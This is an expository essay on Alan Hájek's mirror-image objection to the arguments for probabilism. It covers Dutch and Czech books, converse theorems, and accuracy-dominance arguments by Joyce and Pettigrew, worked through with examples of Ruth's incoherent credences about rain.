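# Hájek's "Arguments for—or against—Probabilism?" and the replies to it

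## What is probabilism, and what does Hájek say is wrong with the arguments for it?

Probabilism is the view that a rational agent's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. It underlies the standard theory of rational choice and Bayesian epistemology, which treats opinions as probabilities and studies how evidence should change them. Philosophers usually defend probabilism with one of four arguments, each based on a mathematical theorem. In *Arguments for—or against—Probabilism?* (2008), Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, accepted the theorems but rejected the arguments as they stand. He argued that each theorem has a mirror-image theorem that is equally true and seems to support the opposite conclusion.

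### Credences and the axioms

Confidence comes in degrees. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek says he is more confident that a tossed coin will land heads than that it will rain in Canberra tomorrow, and more confident still that 2 + 2 = 4. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

Write c(A) for an agent's credence in a proposition A. Her credences are probabilities if they satisfy three axioms, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933:

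- Non-negativity: c(A) ≥ 0 for every proposition A.
- Normalization: c(T) = 1 for every tautology T, that is, for every proposition that logic alone makes true, such as "it will rain or it will not".
- Finite additivity: c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true.

These axioms imply that c(A) cannot exceed 1. A proposition and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so additivity and normalization give c(A) + c(not A) = 1. Since neither term can be negative, neither can exceed 1. Kolmogorov also extended additivity to infinitely many propositions, which Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, opposed. Hájek's objection does not depend on that dispute.

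Suppose Ruth has credence 0.2 that it will rain tomorrow, 0.7 that it will not, and 1 that it will either rain or not. She satisfies non-negativity because none of her credences is negative, and normalization because she gives the tautology credence 1. But she violates additivity, because 0.2 and 0.7 add up to 0.9 rather than 1. If she had instead been only 0.9 confident that it would either rain or not, she would have satisfied additivity but violated normalization. So no probability function can assign 0.2 to a proposition and 0.7 to its negation, whatever the agent's other credences are.

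In the 2008 paper, Hájek calls credences like Ruth's incoherent and credences that obey the axioms coherent. De Finetti used "incoherent" for credences that expose an agent to a guaranteed betting loss. The difference matters when reading the older literature, because incoherent agents are open to such losses by definition in de Finetti's sense, whereas a theorem is needed to show this in Hájek's sense.

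The axioms are partly conventional. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, people could just as well have measured belief from 0 to 100, or from −100 to +100, and a belief of degree 7 makes no sense only because the scale stops at 1. But Ruth's problem doesn't depend on the scale. If all her credences were multiplied by 100, or by any other number, her credences in rain and no rain would still add up to nine tenths of her credence in the tautology.

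The axioms let her fix this in many ways, such as moving to 0.3 and 0.7, to 0.2 and 0.8, or even to 0.99 and 0.01. As Hájek notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the axioms fix the two extremes but don't otherwise settle where an agent should start. She could be certain that some English sentence rules the universe and still be coherent. Probabilism by itself also doesn't cover how credences should change with new evidence. It is a norm, not a description of how people think. Psychologists have found that people commonly violate the axioms, and Hájek takes the rationality at issue to be an ideal better suited to logically omniscient agents than to human beings.

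Although probabilism is a weak requirement, it is not obvious why credences that fail to add up should be irrational. If a credence were just the intensity of a feeling, then, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes, normalization would be the odd rule that people should feel the strongest possible conviction when they contemplate a logical truth. Defenders of probabilism therefore connect credences to something else that can go wrong: the bets an agent would accept, the preferences she has, or the fit between her credences and the facts.

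### Four arguments of one form

The Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability," is that an agent with incoherent credences will find acceptable a set of bets that together guarantee her a loss. The representation theorem argument relies on the result that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as having probabilities for credences and maximizing expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). According to the calibration argument, credences should ideally match frequencies, so that 70 percent of the propositions an agent believes to degree 0.7 are true, and incoherent credences fall needlessly short of this match. According to the accuracy argument, for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth in every possible world.

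These arguments have little subject matter in common, but Hájek found the same skeleton in all of them. Each opens with a theorem of this form:

*If your credences are not probabilities, there exists something that impugns your rationality.*

Each then concludes that rationality requires your credences to be probabilities. In the Dutch book argument the "something" is a set of bets, and in the accuracy argument it is a better set of credences. The representation theorem fits this pattern slightly less well, because it starts from preferences that satisfy certain axioms. But its contrapositive is that an agent who can't be described as an expected utility maximizer must have violated one of those axioms.

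When Hájek calls the arguments for probabilism invalid, he means, as he explains in a footnote, that steps are missing between the theorem and the conclusion, not that the theorem is false. For example, anyone can check the proof that certain betting prices allow a guaranteed loss. But to conclude that a rational agent ought not to have such prices, the argument needs a philosophical premise as well as the arithmetic about payoffs.

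The charge would be trivial if any added premise could answer it, since one can make every argument valid by adding the premise "if all that is true, so is my conclusion". It has weight because the theorems are existential. They show that there exists something bad about being incoherent, but they leave open whether coherent agents are free of it and whether there is also something equally good about being incoherent. A defender of probabilism can close one of these gaps and leave the other open, and summaries of Hájek's paper often conflate the two.

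### A defect that everyone might share

Even if every incoherent agent is open to a guaranteed loss, every coherent agent might be too, for all the theorem implies. Ruth would then gain nothing by making her credences coherent. Hájek compares this to the fact that all philosophers die, which is no reason to avoid philosophy, because everyone else dies too. The argument also needs a converse theorem, which would prove that agents who obey the axioms avoid the defect.

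The original theorem is that every incoherent agent has the defect, and the full converse is that no coherent agent has it. Hájek suggests, with thanks to the philosopher Daniel Nolan, that a weaker converse may be enough, namely that some coherent agents lack the defect. An incoherent agent then cannot avoid the defect but a coherent agent might, which already looks like an incentive to be coherent.

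John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the full converse for bets in 1955. Ramsey seems to have known of it long before, though no proof by him survives. Hájek calls its absence from the usual statement of the argument "a gaping loophole" and wants it added as a premise.

The weaker converse still has its attractions, because full converses are hard to state. Philosophers have given Dutch book arguments for other norms besides the axioms, including conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for updating on evidence. Suppose Ruth violates additivity but always updates by conditionalization. The theorem about additivity implies that some bets guarantee her a loss, which contradicts the converse theorem about conditionalization. Hájek concludes that each converse needs a proviso that the agent obeys all the other norms too, and he doubts that a theorem could ever make the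 proviso precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a way around this. Kemeny and Lehman restricted the bets they allowed, for instance to a finite number, and these restrictions seem to exclude the problem cases. But anyone who relies on the restrictions has to explain why immunity to just those bets should matter so much. The weaker converse, which says only that some coherent agents escape Dutch books altogether, avoids most of these difficulties.

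### A mirror image

Even if we grant the converse in full, so that coherent agents escape and incoherent agents do not, Hájek's other objection still stands, because it does not concern what happens to coherent agents. A mirror-image theorem starts from the same assumption, that your credences are not probabilities, but concludes that there is something that counts in favour of violating the axioms, or at least cancels the case against it. With bets, swapping the buyer and the seller gives such a theorem, since the bets that guaranteed Ruth a loss now guarantee her a gain. If the possible loss is a reason for her to be coherent, the possible gain seems as good a reason for her not to be.

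Adding the converse theorem does not help the original argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem, coherent prices rule out a guaranteed win as well as a guaranteed loss. The mirror-image argument therefore has its own converse theorem, which is as solid as the original one.

Hájek's Venice example helps to distinguish the two gaps, although he uses it for a slightly different purpose, to show that the bare possibility of a harm settles nothing. Anyone who goes to Venice might die a painful death there, and anyone who stays away cannot. The converse is true here, but it would still be silly to conclude that one should never go, because a traveller might also have the happiest week of her life there, which is impossible for anyone who stays away. In the philosophers example, the converse is false, so the argument fails even without a mirror image.

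*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains a similar but rougher argument. A cunning Dutchman might fleece people with incoherent credences, but a Frenchman might reward them. The Frenchman's generosity would not show that incoherent credences are rational, just as a million pounds for believing that the moon is made of cheese would not make that belief rational. It is then unclear why the Dutchman's greed should show that incoherent credences are irrational. Hájek's sure gain is harder to dismiss than the Frenchman's reward, because it comes from the same prices that produce the sure loss, whereas one might say that a theory of rationality can ignore an outsider's whim.

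This half of the objection is easy to overlook, although the abstract of the 2008 paper rests the charge of invalidity on the mirror images. In its discussion of bets, Hájek's own entry on interpretations of probability in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the paper only for the missing converse. After supplying the converse, the entry proceeds as if the argument were complete, with a pointer to further objections elsewhere.

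The mirror image differs from argument to argument. In the betting argument, it is a sure gain, which is an advantage of being incoherent. In the calibration and accuracy arguments, it is a better incoherent alternative. Ruth could improve on her credences by becoming coherent, but she could also improve on them by moving to other incoherent credences. This gives her no reason to keep her current credences or to prefer incoherence as such. It means only that the theorem has not singled out coherence as the way to improve. In the representation theorem argument, the mirror image is a rival representation, which describes the same preferences but gives the agent credences that are not probabilities and has her maximize something other than expected utility.

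Hájek goes further in his abstract, where he promises in each case an argument "of exactly equal strength" for the conclusion that rationality requires credences not to be probabilities. That fits the betting case. For the others, it seems better to conclude only that the theorem gives no reason to prefer coherence, since its mirror image does not show that incoherence is required. Either way, a defender of probabilism needs a further consideration to break the symmetry, and because the mirror images are so different in kind, there is little reason to expect one consideration to work for all four arguments.

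### An objection from a probabilist

Hájek first raised this objection in *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005), where he applied it only to Ramsey's betting argument, which he called arguably the most celebrated argument for subjective Bayesianism. He used the name "Good Book" for bets that guarantee an incoherent agent a gain. By 2008 he had renamed them a "Czech book" and extended the objection to the other arguments for probabilism.

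Hájek was not trying to refute probabilism. He describes himself as a probabilist on some days of the week, and he thinks the best argument for the view is its usefulness. He may have in mind the uses described in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry: philosophers and cognitive scientists use probability functions to model opinion and learning, and decision theory, game theory and accounts of how evidence confirms scientific hypotheses all depend on them. An argument from usefulness doesn't start from a theorem about incoherent agents, so it doesn't face the objection that the theorem has a mirror image. But it also doesn't show that Ruth has made any particular mistake. Probabilism can be very useful to philosophers and scientists even if someone whose credences in rain and no rain add up to 0.9 hasn't reasoned badly.

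## Do sure losses show that credences should be probabilities?

The Dutch book argument starts from an agent's fair price for a bet, the price at which she is equally willing to buy or sell it. If the bet pays $1 when a proposition is true and nothing otherwise, the argument assumes that her fair price in dollars equals her credence in the proposition. Ruth's credences in rain and no rain are 0.2 and 0.7, so her fair prices are $0.20 for a $1 bet on rain and $0.70 for a $1 bet on no rain.

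Suppose a bookmaker buys both bets from Ruth at those prices. She takes in $0.90, but exactly one of the bets will win, so she must pay out $1 tomorrow. These trades form a Dutch book, because she loses $0.10 whatever the weather. If the bookmaker instead sells her both bets at the same prices, she pays $0.90 and collects $1. The trades then form a Czech book, which guarantees her a gain of $0.10.

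### Four theorems and a tie

Both results hold for every incoherent agent, and both have a converse:

- Dutch book theorem: if an agent's credences violate the axioms, there is a set of bets, each fair by her lights, that together guarantee her a loss.
- Converse Dutch book theorem: if her credences obey the axioms, there is no such set.
- Czech book theorem: if her credences violate the axioms, there is a set of bets, each fair by her lights, that together guarantee her a gain.
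- Converse Czech book theorem: if her credences obey the axioms, there is no such set.

*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that, for finitely many bets, Kemeny and Lehman's converse Dutch book theorem is "easily shown by considering expectations".

Suppose a coherent agent has credence p in A, and at her fair price of $pS she buys a bet that pays $S if A is true. (If S is negative, she is selling.) She ends up with (1 − p)S if A is true and −pS if it is false. Because she is coherent, her credence in not-A is 1 − p, so the expected value of the bet is

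p(1 − p)S − (1 − p)pS = 0.

If she makes several such bets, the whole set also has expected value zero, because with probabilities as weights, the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. An expected value is a weighted average of the possible results, so it would be negative if she lost in every possible case. There must therefore be at least one case in which she does not lose. The same reasoning rules out a gain in every case, which proves the converse Czech book theorem too.

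In *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), Richard Pettigrew explains the theorems with a picture from de Finetti. Ruth's credences in rain and no rain are the point (0.2, 0.7). The truth values are (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't. Coherent credences lie on the line between those two points, and Ruth's point lies below it. The arrow to her point from the nearest point on the line, (0.25, 0.75), has components −0.05 and −0.05. Treated as stakes, these numbers mean selling equal bets on rain and on no rain, which is the Dutch book. The reverse arrow gives the Czech book. If her credences were on the line, no arrow would give bets with a sure loss or a sure gain.

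So coherent agents give up a chance of sure gains in return for safety from sure losses. The four theorems don't imply that the safety is worth more than the chance, and in Ruth's case each is worth ten cents.

One might reply that people who would exploit Ruth are much more common than people who would enrich her. Hájek answered in 2005 that this is a contingent fact about the agent's surroundings, whereas probabilism is a claim about all rational agents. He adds in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the theorem doesn't depend on the bookmaker's motives, since Ruth would still lose ten cents if a fool or a kindly benefactor bought both bets from her by accident. If she rightly believes there are no cunning bookmakers nearby, probabilism should not require her to believe otherwise.

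### Bets that are better than fair

Hájek's repair in the 2008 paper replaces "fair" with "fair or favourable" in all four theorems. An agent who would pay $0.20 for a bet would be even happier to pay $0.15, so there is no reason to consider only bets at exactly her fair price.

The Dutch and Czech book theorems remain true after the change because fair bets still count. The converse Dutch book theorem also remains true, because if no single bet has a negative expected value, the total cannot have one either. But the converse Czech book theorem is now false. A coherent agent has credence 1 in any tautology, so she values a $1 bet on it at $1. If someone offers her that bet for $0.80, she will buy it and gain $0.20 for certain.

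This breaks the tie, because everyone can now make a sure gain but only incoherent agents can suffer a sure loss. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Ada has credences 0.2 in rain and 0.8 in no rain. Ada would accept Ruth's Czech book, because $0.20 is a fair price to her and $0.70 is a bargain, and she would make the same ten cents. She would refuse Ruth's Dutch book, because she would have to sell a bet for $0.70 that she values at $0.80.

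The original four theorems are still true, so only incoherent agents can make a sure gain from bets at exactly their fair prices. But it is hard to see why Ruth should care whether her ten cents came from a fair bet or a bargain. Hájek credits the better formulation to Ramsey, who wrote of the odds "acceptable" to an agent. Both bargains and fair bets are acceptable, so on this reading the tie arose only because later authors restricted the argument to fair bets.

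Recent versions of the argument have the same feature. In *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, Pettigrew (2018) assumes that an agent must pay any price below her credence times the stake, must refuse any price above it, and may do either at exactly that price. Ruth still loses under this rule when every bet looks favorable to her. If she sells the two bets for $0.23 and $0.73, she takes in $0.96 and pays out $1. Pettigrew then adds a domination premise, on which credences are irrational if they require choices certain to leave the agent worse off than other choices she could have made.

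In the 2013 post, the corresponding premise is that an agent is irrational if she makes such choices when she could have avoided them. The argument then needs the converse theorem to show that coherent agents can avoid them, and Pettigrew combines the two theorems into a single premise. He states the converse slightly too strongly, because his version says that coherent agents also avoid sets of bets that might lose and cannot gain. A coherent agent who is certain of rain would pay $1 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and at best she breaks even. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that coherent agents avoid sets of bets that lose in every possible case.

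Pettigrew has the same emphasis in *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), where he writes that credences that break the rules "will always guide action in some way that is bad or undesirable". A Czech book is compatible with that, since credences that guide Ruth badly in one choice may guide her well in another. Hájek still has the best answer to why the bad guidance should count for more, which is that coherent agents can have sure gains too.

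### Would Ruth take the bets?

Hájek thinks that even the repaired argument faces a dilemma. Read literally, the argument is about a financial danger to Ruth, but she can avoid the danger by declining the bets. She only has to notice that the two sales together would cost her ten cents.

Some philosophers have tried to remove this way out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Vineberg discusses a scenario in which the agent must announce her prices and then accept whichever side of each bet her opponent chooses. Vineberg points out that the opponent might choose the side on which the agent gains, and if she expects this, it is in her interest to announce incoherent prices. If the opponent is also trying to make as much money as possible, he would give her a sure gain only by mistake, which rules out the Czech book. But few people have to bet against a competent adversary who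 picks the side.

Even in that situation, the prices an agent should announce may differ from the credences she should have. Suppose she has to price a bet on a sentence she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but she doesn't know which. Any price strictly between $0 and $1 exposes her to a sure loss, whereas $0 or $1 might be exactly right. Gambling on one of these may be prudent, but a credence of about one half seems to reflect her evidence better.

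Brian Hedden raised a different doubt in 2013, about whether incoherent credences support the prices in the first place. He thinks that an agent should choose whatever has the highest expected value by her own credences, even if they are incoherent. If Ruth sells the rain bet for $0.20, she loses $0.80 if it rains and gains $0.20 if it doesn't. By her credences, the expected value is

0.2 × (−0.80) + 0.7 × 0.20 = −0.02,

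so she should not sell. Selling the bet on no rain for $0.70 comes out at −0.07, and buying the two bets comes out at +0.02 and +0.07. On Hedden's rule, then, Ruth turns down both halves of the Dutch book and accepts both halves of the Czech book. For these bets she behaves just like a coherent agent with credences of 2/9 and 7/9. Bets at a price equal to the agent's credence have an expected value of zero only if her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, and this, as Vineberg notes, is a substantial part of what the argument set out to prove.

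Pettigrew replies that each rule gives strange advice in some cases. The standard rule requires someone with credence 0.99 both in a proposition and in its negation to pay £98 for a bet that pays £100, which seems foolish. But suppose Dima has credence 0.01 that it will rain, Esther has credence 0.99 that it will, and both have credence 0 that it won't. Hedden's rule requires both of them to pay anything up to the full stake for a bet on rain, even though Dima's credence in rain is almost as low as it could be. Pettigrew also shows that Hedden's rule can contradict itself. For some incoherent credences, it recommends a bet on rain if the agent considers only whether it rains, and the opposite bet if she also divides the possibilities by whether it is windy.

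He therefore suggests that incoherent agents may follow either rule, and that credences are irrational if they even permit a series of choices with a sure loss. Ruth may then sell both bets, so her credences count as irrational. This argument needs a stronger premise about domination. Pettigrew expects that anyone who accepts the weaker premise will accept the stronger one, but this is less obvious in a case like Ruth's, since she can permissibly choose in a way that avoids the loss.

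### Two prices for one thing

The other side of Hájek's dilemma is a reading on which nobody needs to lose money. Ramsey wrote that the choices of an incoherent agent would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he thought absurd. Brian Skyrms developed this idea. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt (1993) calls the flaw "divided-mind inconsistency": the agent values the same thing in two different ways at the same time, and the sure loss only illustrates this. For example, Ruth values a $1 bet on "it will rain or it will not" at $1. A $1 bet on rain together with a $1 bet on no rain also pays $1 in every case, but she values the pair at $0.90.

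Declining the bets doesn't help Ruth here, because she would still have two prices for one thing. The Czech book no longer counts against the Dutch book either, because both are evidence of the same flaw. The same gap between her prices gains her ten cents in one and loses her ten cents in the other. Armendt allows that a large enough reward could make inconsistency worthwhile, but he thinks it would still be a flaw. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) measures incoherence by the size of the best available Dutch book, which is zero exactly when the agent is coherent. With the same limits on stakes, the best Czech book would be just as large and would serve equally well as a measure.

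In the 2008 paper, Hájek objects that this version also needs a converse theorem, showing that agents who obey the axioms are free of inconsistency, and says that he has not seen one. The proof is short for the particular inconsistency that Armendt describes. Suppose a coherent agent values every package of bets by its expected payoff, and two packages have equal payoffs in every possible case. The expected payoff depends only on those payoffs and her credences, so she must value the packages equally, however someone describes them.

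Hájek asks for freedom from all inconsistency, which no theorem about credences could provide. An agent with coherent credences might still prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. But Ruth is alleged to have one specific fault, and it seems enough to show that coherent agents can avoid it. The converse Dutch book theorem likewise doesn't protect coherent agents from every financial mistake. Hájek himself points out that a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars is worse than the certain loss of a penny.

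The package principle, that the value of a set of bets to an agent is the sum of the values of the individual bets, is a more serious problem for this reading. Without it, Ruth's prices for the two separate bets don't determine what the pair is worth to her. She could value the pair at $1, the same as the bet on the tautology, and she would then have no divided mind.

Frederic Schick and Patrick Maher both reject the principle. Armendt illustrates Schick's objection with someone who has $2, needs $1 for the bus and would prefer a $6 cab. He would risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands six, and he would make the same bet on a five. But he wouldn't make both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk. Hájek adds a case in which one bet affects another. A man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so if he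 bets on Labour he should be less confident about her mood. Excluding such cases by definition would not save the argument. An agent might violate the axioms only in such cases, and then the Dutch book theorem would be false.

Armendt replies that someone who minds losing $2 more than twice as much as losing $1 should already have objected to an earlier assumption, that an agent's odds stay the same when the stakes double. He thinks such a critic is rejecting the whole approach to credences rather than finding a gap in the argument. This is a reasonable answer to the bus case, but Armendt grants that it covers only bets that are worth less together than apart. Ruth's bets would be worth more together, because each is a gamble on its own but the pair guarantees a dollar, and people often pay extra for certainty. Armendt's own example is a person who overpays for insurance with broad coverage.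 An agent who dislikes risk might have coherent credences of 0.25 and 0.75 and still set prices that don't add up, paying only $0.20 and $0.70 for the separate bets but $1 for the pair.

Paying the bets in units of utility instead of dollars would deal with bus fares and ordinary dislike of risk. But philosophers usually define utility through a representation theorem, and Hájek observes that such a theorem is already an argument for probabilism, which threatens to make the Dutch book superfluous. David Christensen tried to avoid this by considering "simple agents", who care only about money and value each dollar equally. He argued that if incoherent beliefs are defective in a simple agent, they are defective in anyone who has them. Vineberg answers that the defect belongs to the simple agent's beliefs and preferences taken together, so people with other preferences may not share it. *Dutch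 Book Argument in favor of Probabilism?* also rejects Armendt's and Christensen's versions, along with a similar one by Colin Howson. Vineberg does accept that if an agent's credences guide her evaluations in the idealized way the argument assumes, incoherence is a defect in how she evaluates her options. But she sees little reason to think that rationality requires credences to have this connection with bets.

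## Does the aim of accuracy require credences to be probabilities?

The calibration and accuracy arguments do not depend on how an agent bets, because they concern how well her credences fit the facts. Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony argued in the 1980s that anyone with incoherent credences could adopt coherent ones that are better calibrated, meaning closer to the actual frequencies, however the world turns out. But she could also adopt better-calibrated credences that are still incoherent. The argument therefore also needs the converse, that no alternative to coherent credences is better calibrated in every case. This has a short proof if the credences are fractions and each proposition belongs to a large class of similar ones, because coherent credences then match the frequencies exactly in some possible world, and nothing can be better calibrated there. Without the large classes, the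 converse is false. Credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain are perfectly calibrated whatever the weather, since exactly one of the two propositions is true, so they are always better calibrated than the coherent credences 0.2 and 0.8. This example also suggests that calibration is a poor goal. Joyce (1998) pointed out in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* that someone who knows that exactly two of four propositions are true can calibrate herself perfectly by giving each a credence of 0.5 and ignoring strong evidence about which two they are.

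### A better alternative in every world

The philosopher James Joyce proposed that credences should instead be close to the truth values, which are 1 for true propositions and 0 for false ones. He set several conditions for a measure of inaccuracy. For example, moving one credence closer to the truth without changing the others must reduce inaccuracy. He then proved that, on any measure that meets these conditions, every incoherent credence function has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible world.

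It matters that Joyce's theorem gives Ruth a single set of credences that is more accurate than her own whether or not it rains. In any particular world, credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood would be coherent and more accurate than her credences, but that doesn't help her, because she doesn't know which world she is in.

The Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and truth values, shows how this works. Lower scores are better.

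| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.7 (Ruth) | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.225 and 0.725 (incoherent) | 1.12625 | 0.12625 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 (coherent) | 1.125 | 0.125 |

In de Finetti's picture, (0.25, 0.75) is the nearest point to Ruth's on the line of coherent credences. The shortest route to the line meets it at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem Ruth's squared distance from either possible truth is her squared distance from the line plus the squared distance from (0.25, 0.75) to that truth. Her squared distance from the line is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, so moving to (0.25, 0.75) reduces her squared distance from the truth by 0.005 in both cases.

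But going only halfway also improves accuracy. Credences of 0.225 and 0.725 are still incoherent, because they add up to 0.95, yet they are more accurate than Ruth's whatever the weather.

De Finetti had already proved the theorem for the Brier score and its weighted versions, as a result about a miser who is fined for inaccurate forecasts. He was free to choose the rule that sets the fine, because a miser will try to reduce the fine whatever the rule is. Joyce needed a rule that measures accuracy, because an agent who cares about accuracy has no reason to minimize a score that measures something else.

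### Where can Ruth stop?

The natural reply to the mirror image is that Ruth shouldn't stop at 0.225 and 0.725. Those credences are incoherent, so the theorem applies to them too, as it does to any other incoherent credences she might try. If she wants credences that no others are certain to beat, they must be coherent.

This reply needs the converse theorem, that nothing dominates coherent credences. Otherwise, other credences might dominate 0.25 and 0.75, and others might dominate those, without end. Suppose someone can name any whole number and receive that many dollars. Whatever she names, a larger number would have been better, but it would be odd to call her irrational for naming a billion. The 1998 theorem did not include a converse, and Joyce conceded in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009) that he had not adequately defended the converse.

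Pettigrew uses the converse as a working premise. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011, revised 2023), relies on a norm called Undominated Dominance, which says that an option is irrational if another option is better in every world and nothing even weakly dominates that other option. This norm doesn't make the person who names a billion dollars irrational, but it does make Ruth irrational, provided that nothing dominates 0.25 and 0.75. The halfway credences dominate hers, but they no longer help her because 0.25 and 0.75 dominate them.

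The converse, that coherent credences are never dominated, holds for the Brier score because the score is strictly proper, which means that an agent with coherent credences always expects them to score better than any others. If some other credences scored at least as well in every world, the agent would expect them to score at least as well as her own, which contradicts strict propriety.

To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, take an agent with credence p in a proposition. The score she expects for a credence of x is

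p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when x = p. Ada, whose credences in rain and no rain are 0.2 and 0.8, expects a score of 0.32 for her own credences and 0.325 for 0.25 and 0.75. The latter would be more accurate if it rained, but they would be less accurate if it didn't.

### Scores that favour incoherence

Other scores give the opposite result. The absolute-value score adds up the distances without squaring them. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election. A person with credence 1/3 in each scores 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whoever wins. A person with credence 0 in each is certain that each candidate will lose, even though one of them must win, yet she scores 1, which is more accurate on this measure.

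Cubing the distances also favours incoherence. Credences of 1/3 then score about 0.370, whereas credences of 0.4, which add up to 1.2, score 0.344, which counts as more accurate. Joyce's 1998 conditions exclude this way of scoring, but only through a symmetry condition, and by 2009 he thought the objections to that condition had merit.

Some of these results may count less against probabilism than they seem to. Joyce describes Dennis Lindley's 1982 theorem that, for a broad class of scores, including the cubed one, a fixed formula turns any undominated credences into probabilities. With cubed distances, the best equal credences for the three candidates are about 0.414, which the formula turns into 1/3. We could regard someone who used this score as reporting ordinary probabilities on a nonlinear scale.

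The absolute-value score lies outside Lindley's class, but Patrick Maher defends it. He thinks it is natural to measure inaccuracy by absolute differences, as teachers in effect do when they average marks. Joyce replies that archery targets are marked with circles rather than diamonds, which score arrows by their straight-line distance from the centre. Adding the vertical and horizontal distances instead would rank an arrow 9 inches low and 2 inches wide above one 6 inches low and 6 inches wide, even though the first landed farther from the centre. This reply doesn't settle much, since it is unclear why credences should be scored like arrows rather than like exam marks. The election result is a better objection to Maher, but it assumes that credences of 1/3 are reasonable.

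### Joyce's second theorem

That assumption is the basis of Joyce's 2009 argument. His main condition, Coherent Admissibility, is that no credence function dominates a coherent one under a reasonable scoring rule. His other conditions are that moving credences uniformly closer to the truth improves the score, and that scores are finite and change continuously with the credences. He concludes that, for exclusive and exhaustive propositions, every incoherent credence function is dominated by some coherent one, and no coherent one is dominated. The second claim restates Coherent Admissibility. The first is more surprising, because none of the conditions directly counts against incoherent credences.

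As printed, Coherent Admissibility forbids any credence function from scoring at least as well as a coherent one in every world and better in some. Joyce has since corrected this in a note on the online copy, so that a reasonable rule must also forbid a different credence function from tying with a coherent one in every world.

We can see why by comparing Ruth with coherent agents whose credences in rain range from 0.2 to 0.3. An agent with credences of 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in no rain scores better than Ruth if it rains, because the agent has a higher credence in rain and the same credence in no rain, but scores worse if it stays dry. An agent with credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.8 in no rain scores worse than Ruth if it rains and better if it stays dry. So as the credence in rain rises from 0.2 to 0.3, there is a point where the agents start to beat Ruth if it rains and a point where they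 stop beating her if it stays dry.

As credence in rain increases, there is a point where coherent agents start to beat Ruth if it rains, and a point where they stop beating her if it doesn't. If the starting point comes first, the agents between the two points beat Ruth whatever the weather. With the Brier score, these agents have credences in rain between about 0.248 and 0.255. If the stopping point comes first, Ruth beats the agents in between whatever the weather, which Coherent Admissibility forbids. The two points might also coincide, in which case Ruth ties with the agent at that point and no coherent agent beats her both when it rains and when it doesn't.

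Under the absolute-value score, credences of x in rain and y in no rain score (1 − x) + y if it rains and x + (1 − y) if it doesn't. These add up to 2, so improving the score in one case worsens it in the other. The score therefore meets the printed condition for two propositions, but no incoherent credences are dominated either. Ruth scores 1.5 and 0.5, the same as someone with credences of 0.25 and 0.75. Joyce's theorem is false for this score unless the condition excludes ties. With more than two propositions, Joyce uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, to find the better alternative.

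### Does Coherent Admissibility beg the question?

Hájek objected to Joyce's argument before it was published. Joyce wanted to show that coherent credences are better than incoherent ones, but, Hájek argued, he assumed a condition that protects coherent credences from the start. Hájek imagines a Mr. Incoherent, who proposes a principle of Incoherent Admissibility that protects incoherent credences in the same way, so Joyce needs a reason to prefer his own principle.

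His reason is based on objective chance. For any coherent credences, an agent could learn that those numbers are the objective chances and have no other relevant evidence. According to David Lewis's Principal Principle, she should then adopt them as her credences. A scoring rule on which other credences dominated them would rule out the credences that her evidence supports. Mr. Incoherent cannot defend his credences this way, because chances are probabilities.

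If other credences scored the same as the chances in every world, they would seem just as permissible. To rule out such ties, Joyce must assume that the agent's evidence makes the chances the only rational credences for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* states the argument with this stronger assumption.

Hájek answered that some coherent credences could never match known chances. An agent can have credences in propositions about the chances themselves, and it isn't obvious that those propositions have chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that ethical and mathematical propositions may also lack them. Even if propositions about chances do have chances, an agent may be unable to match them. Philosophers call a chance function modest if it gives its own correctness a chance below 1. An agent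 who learns that a modest function is correct has credence 1 in its correctness, so her credences can't match it everywhere. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025) have worked out how credences should fit such functions, but Joyce's argument relies on an exact match.

Hájek also pointed to coherent credences that seem irrational on any evidence. For example, someone might be very confident that it is raining and that she isn't confident that it is raining, which is a version of Moore's paradox. Joyce could restrict his argument to first-order propositions, which are not about chances or credences, but then it would establish probabilism only for those propositions.

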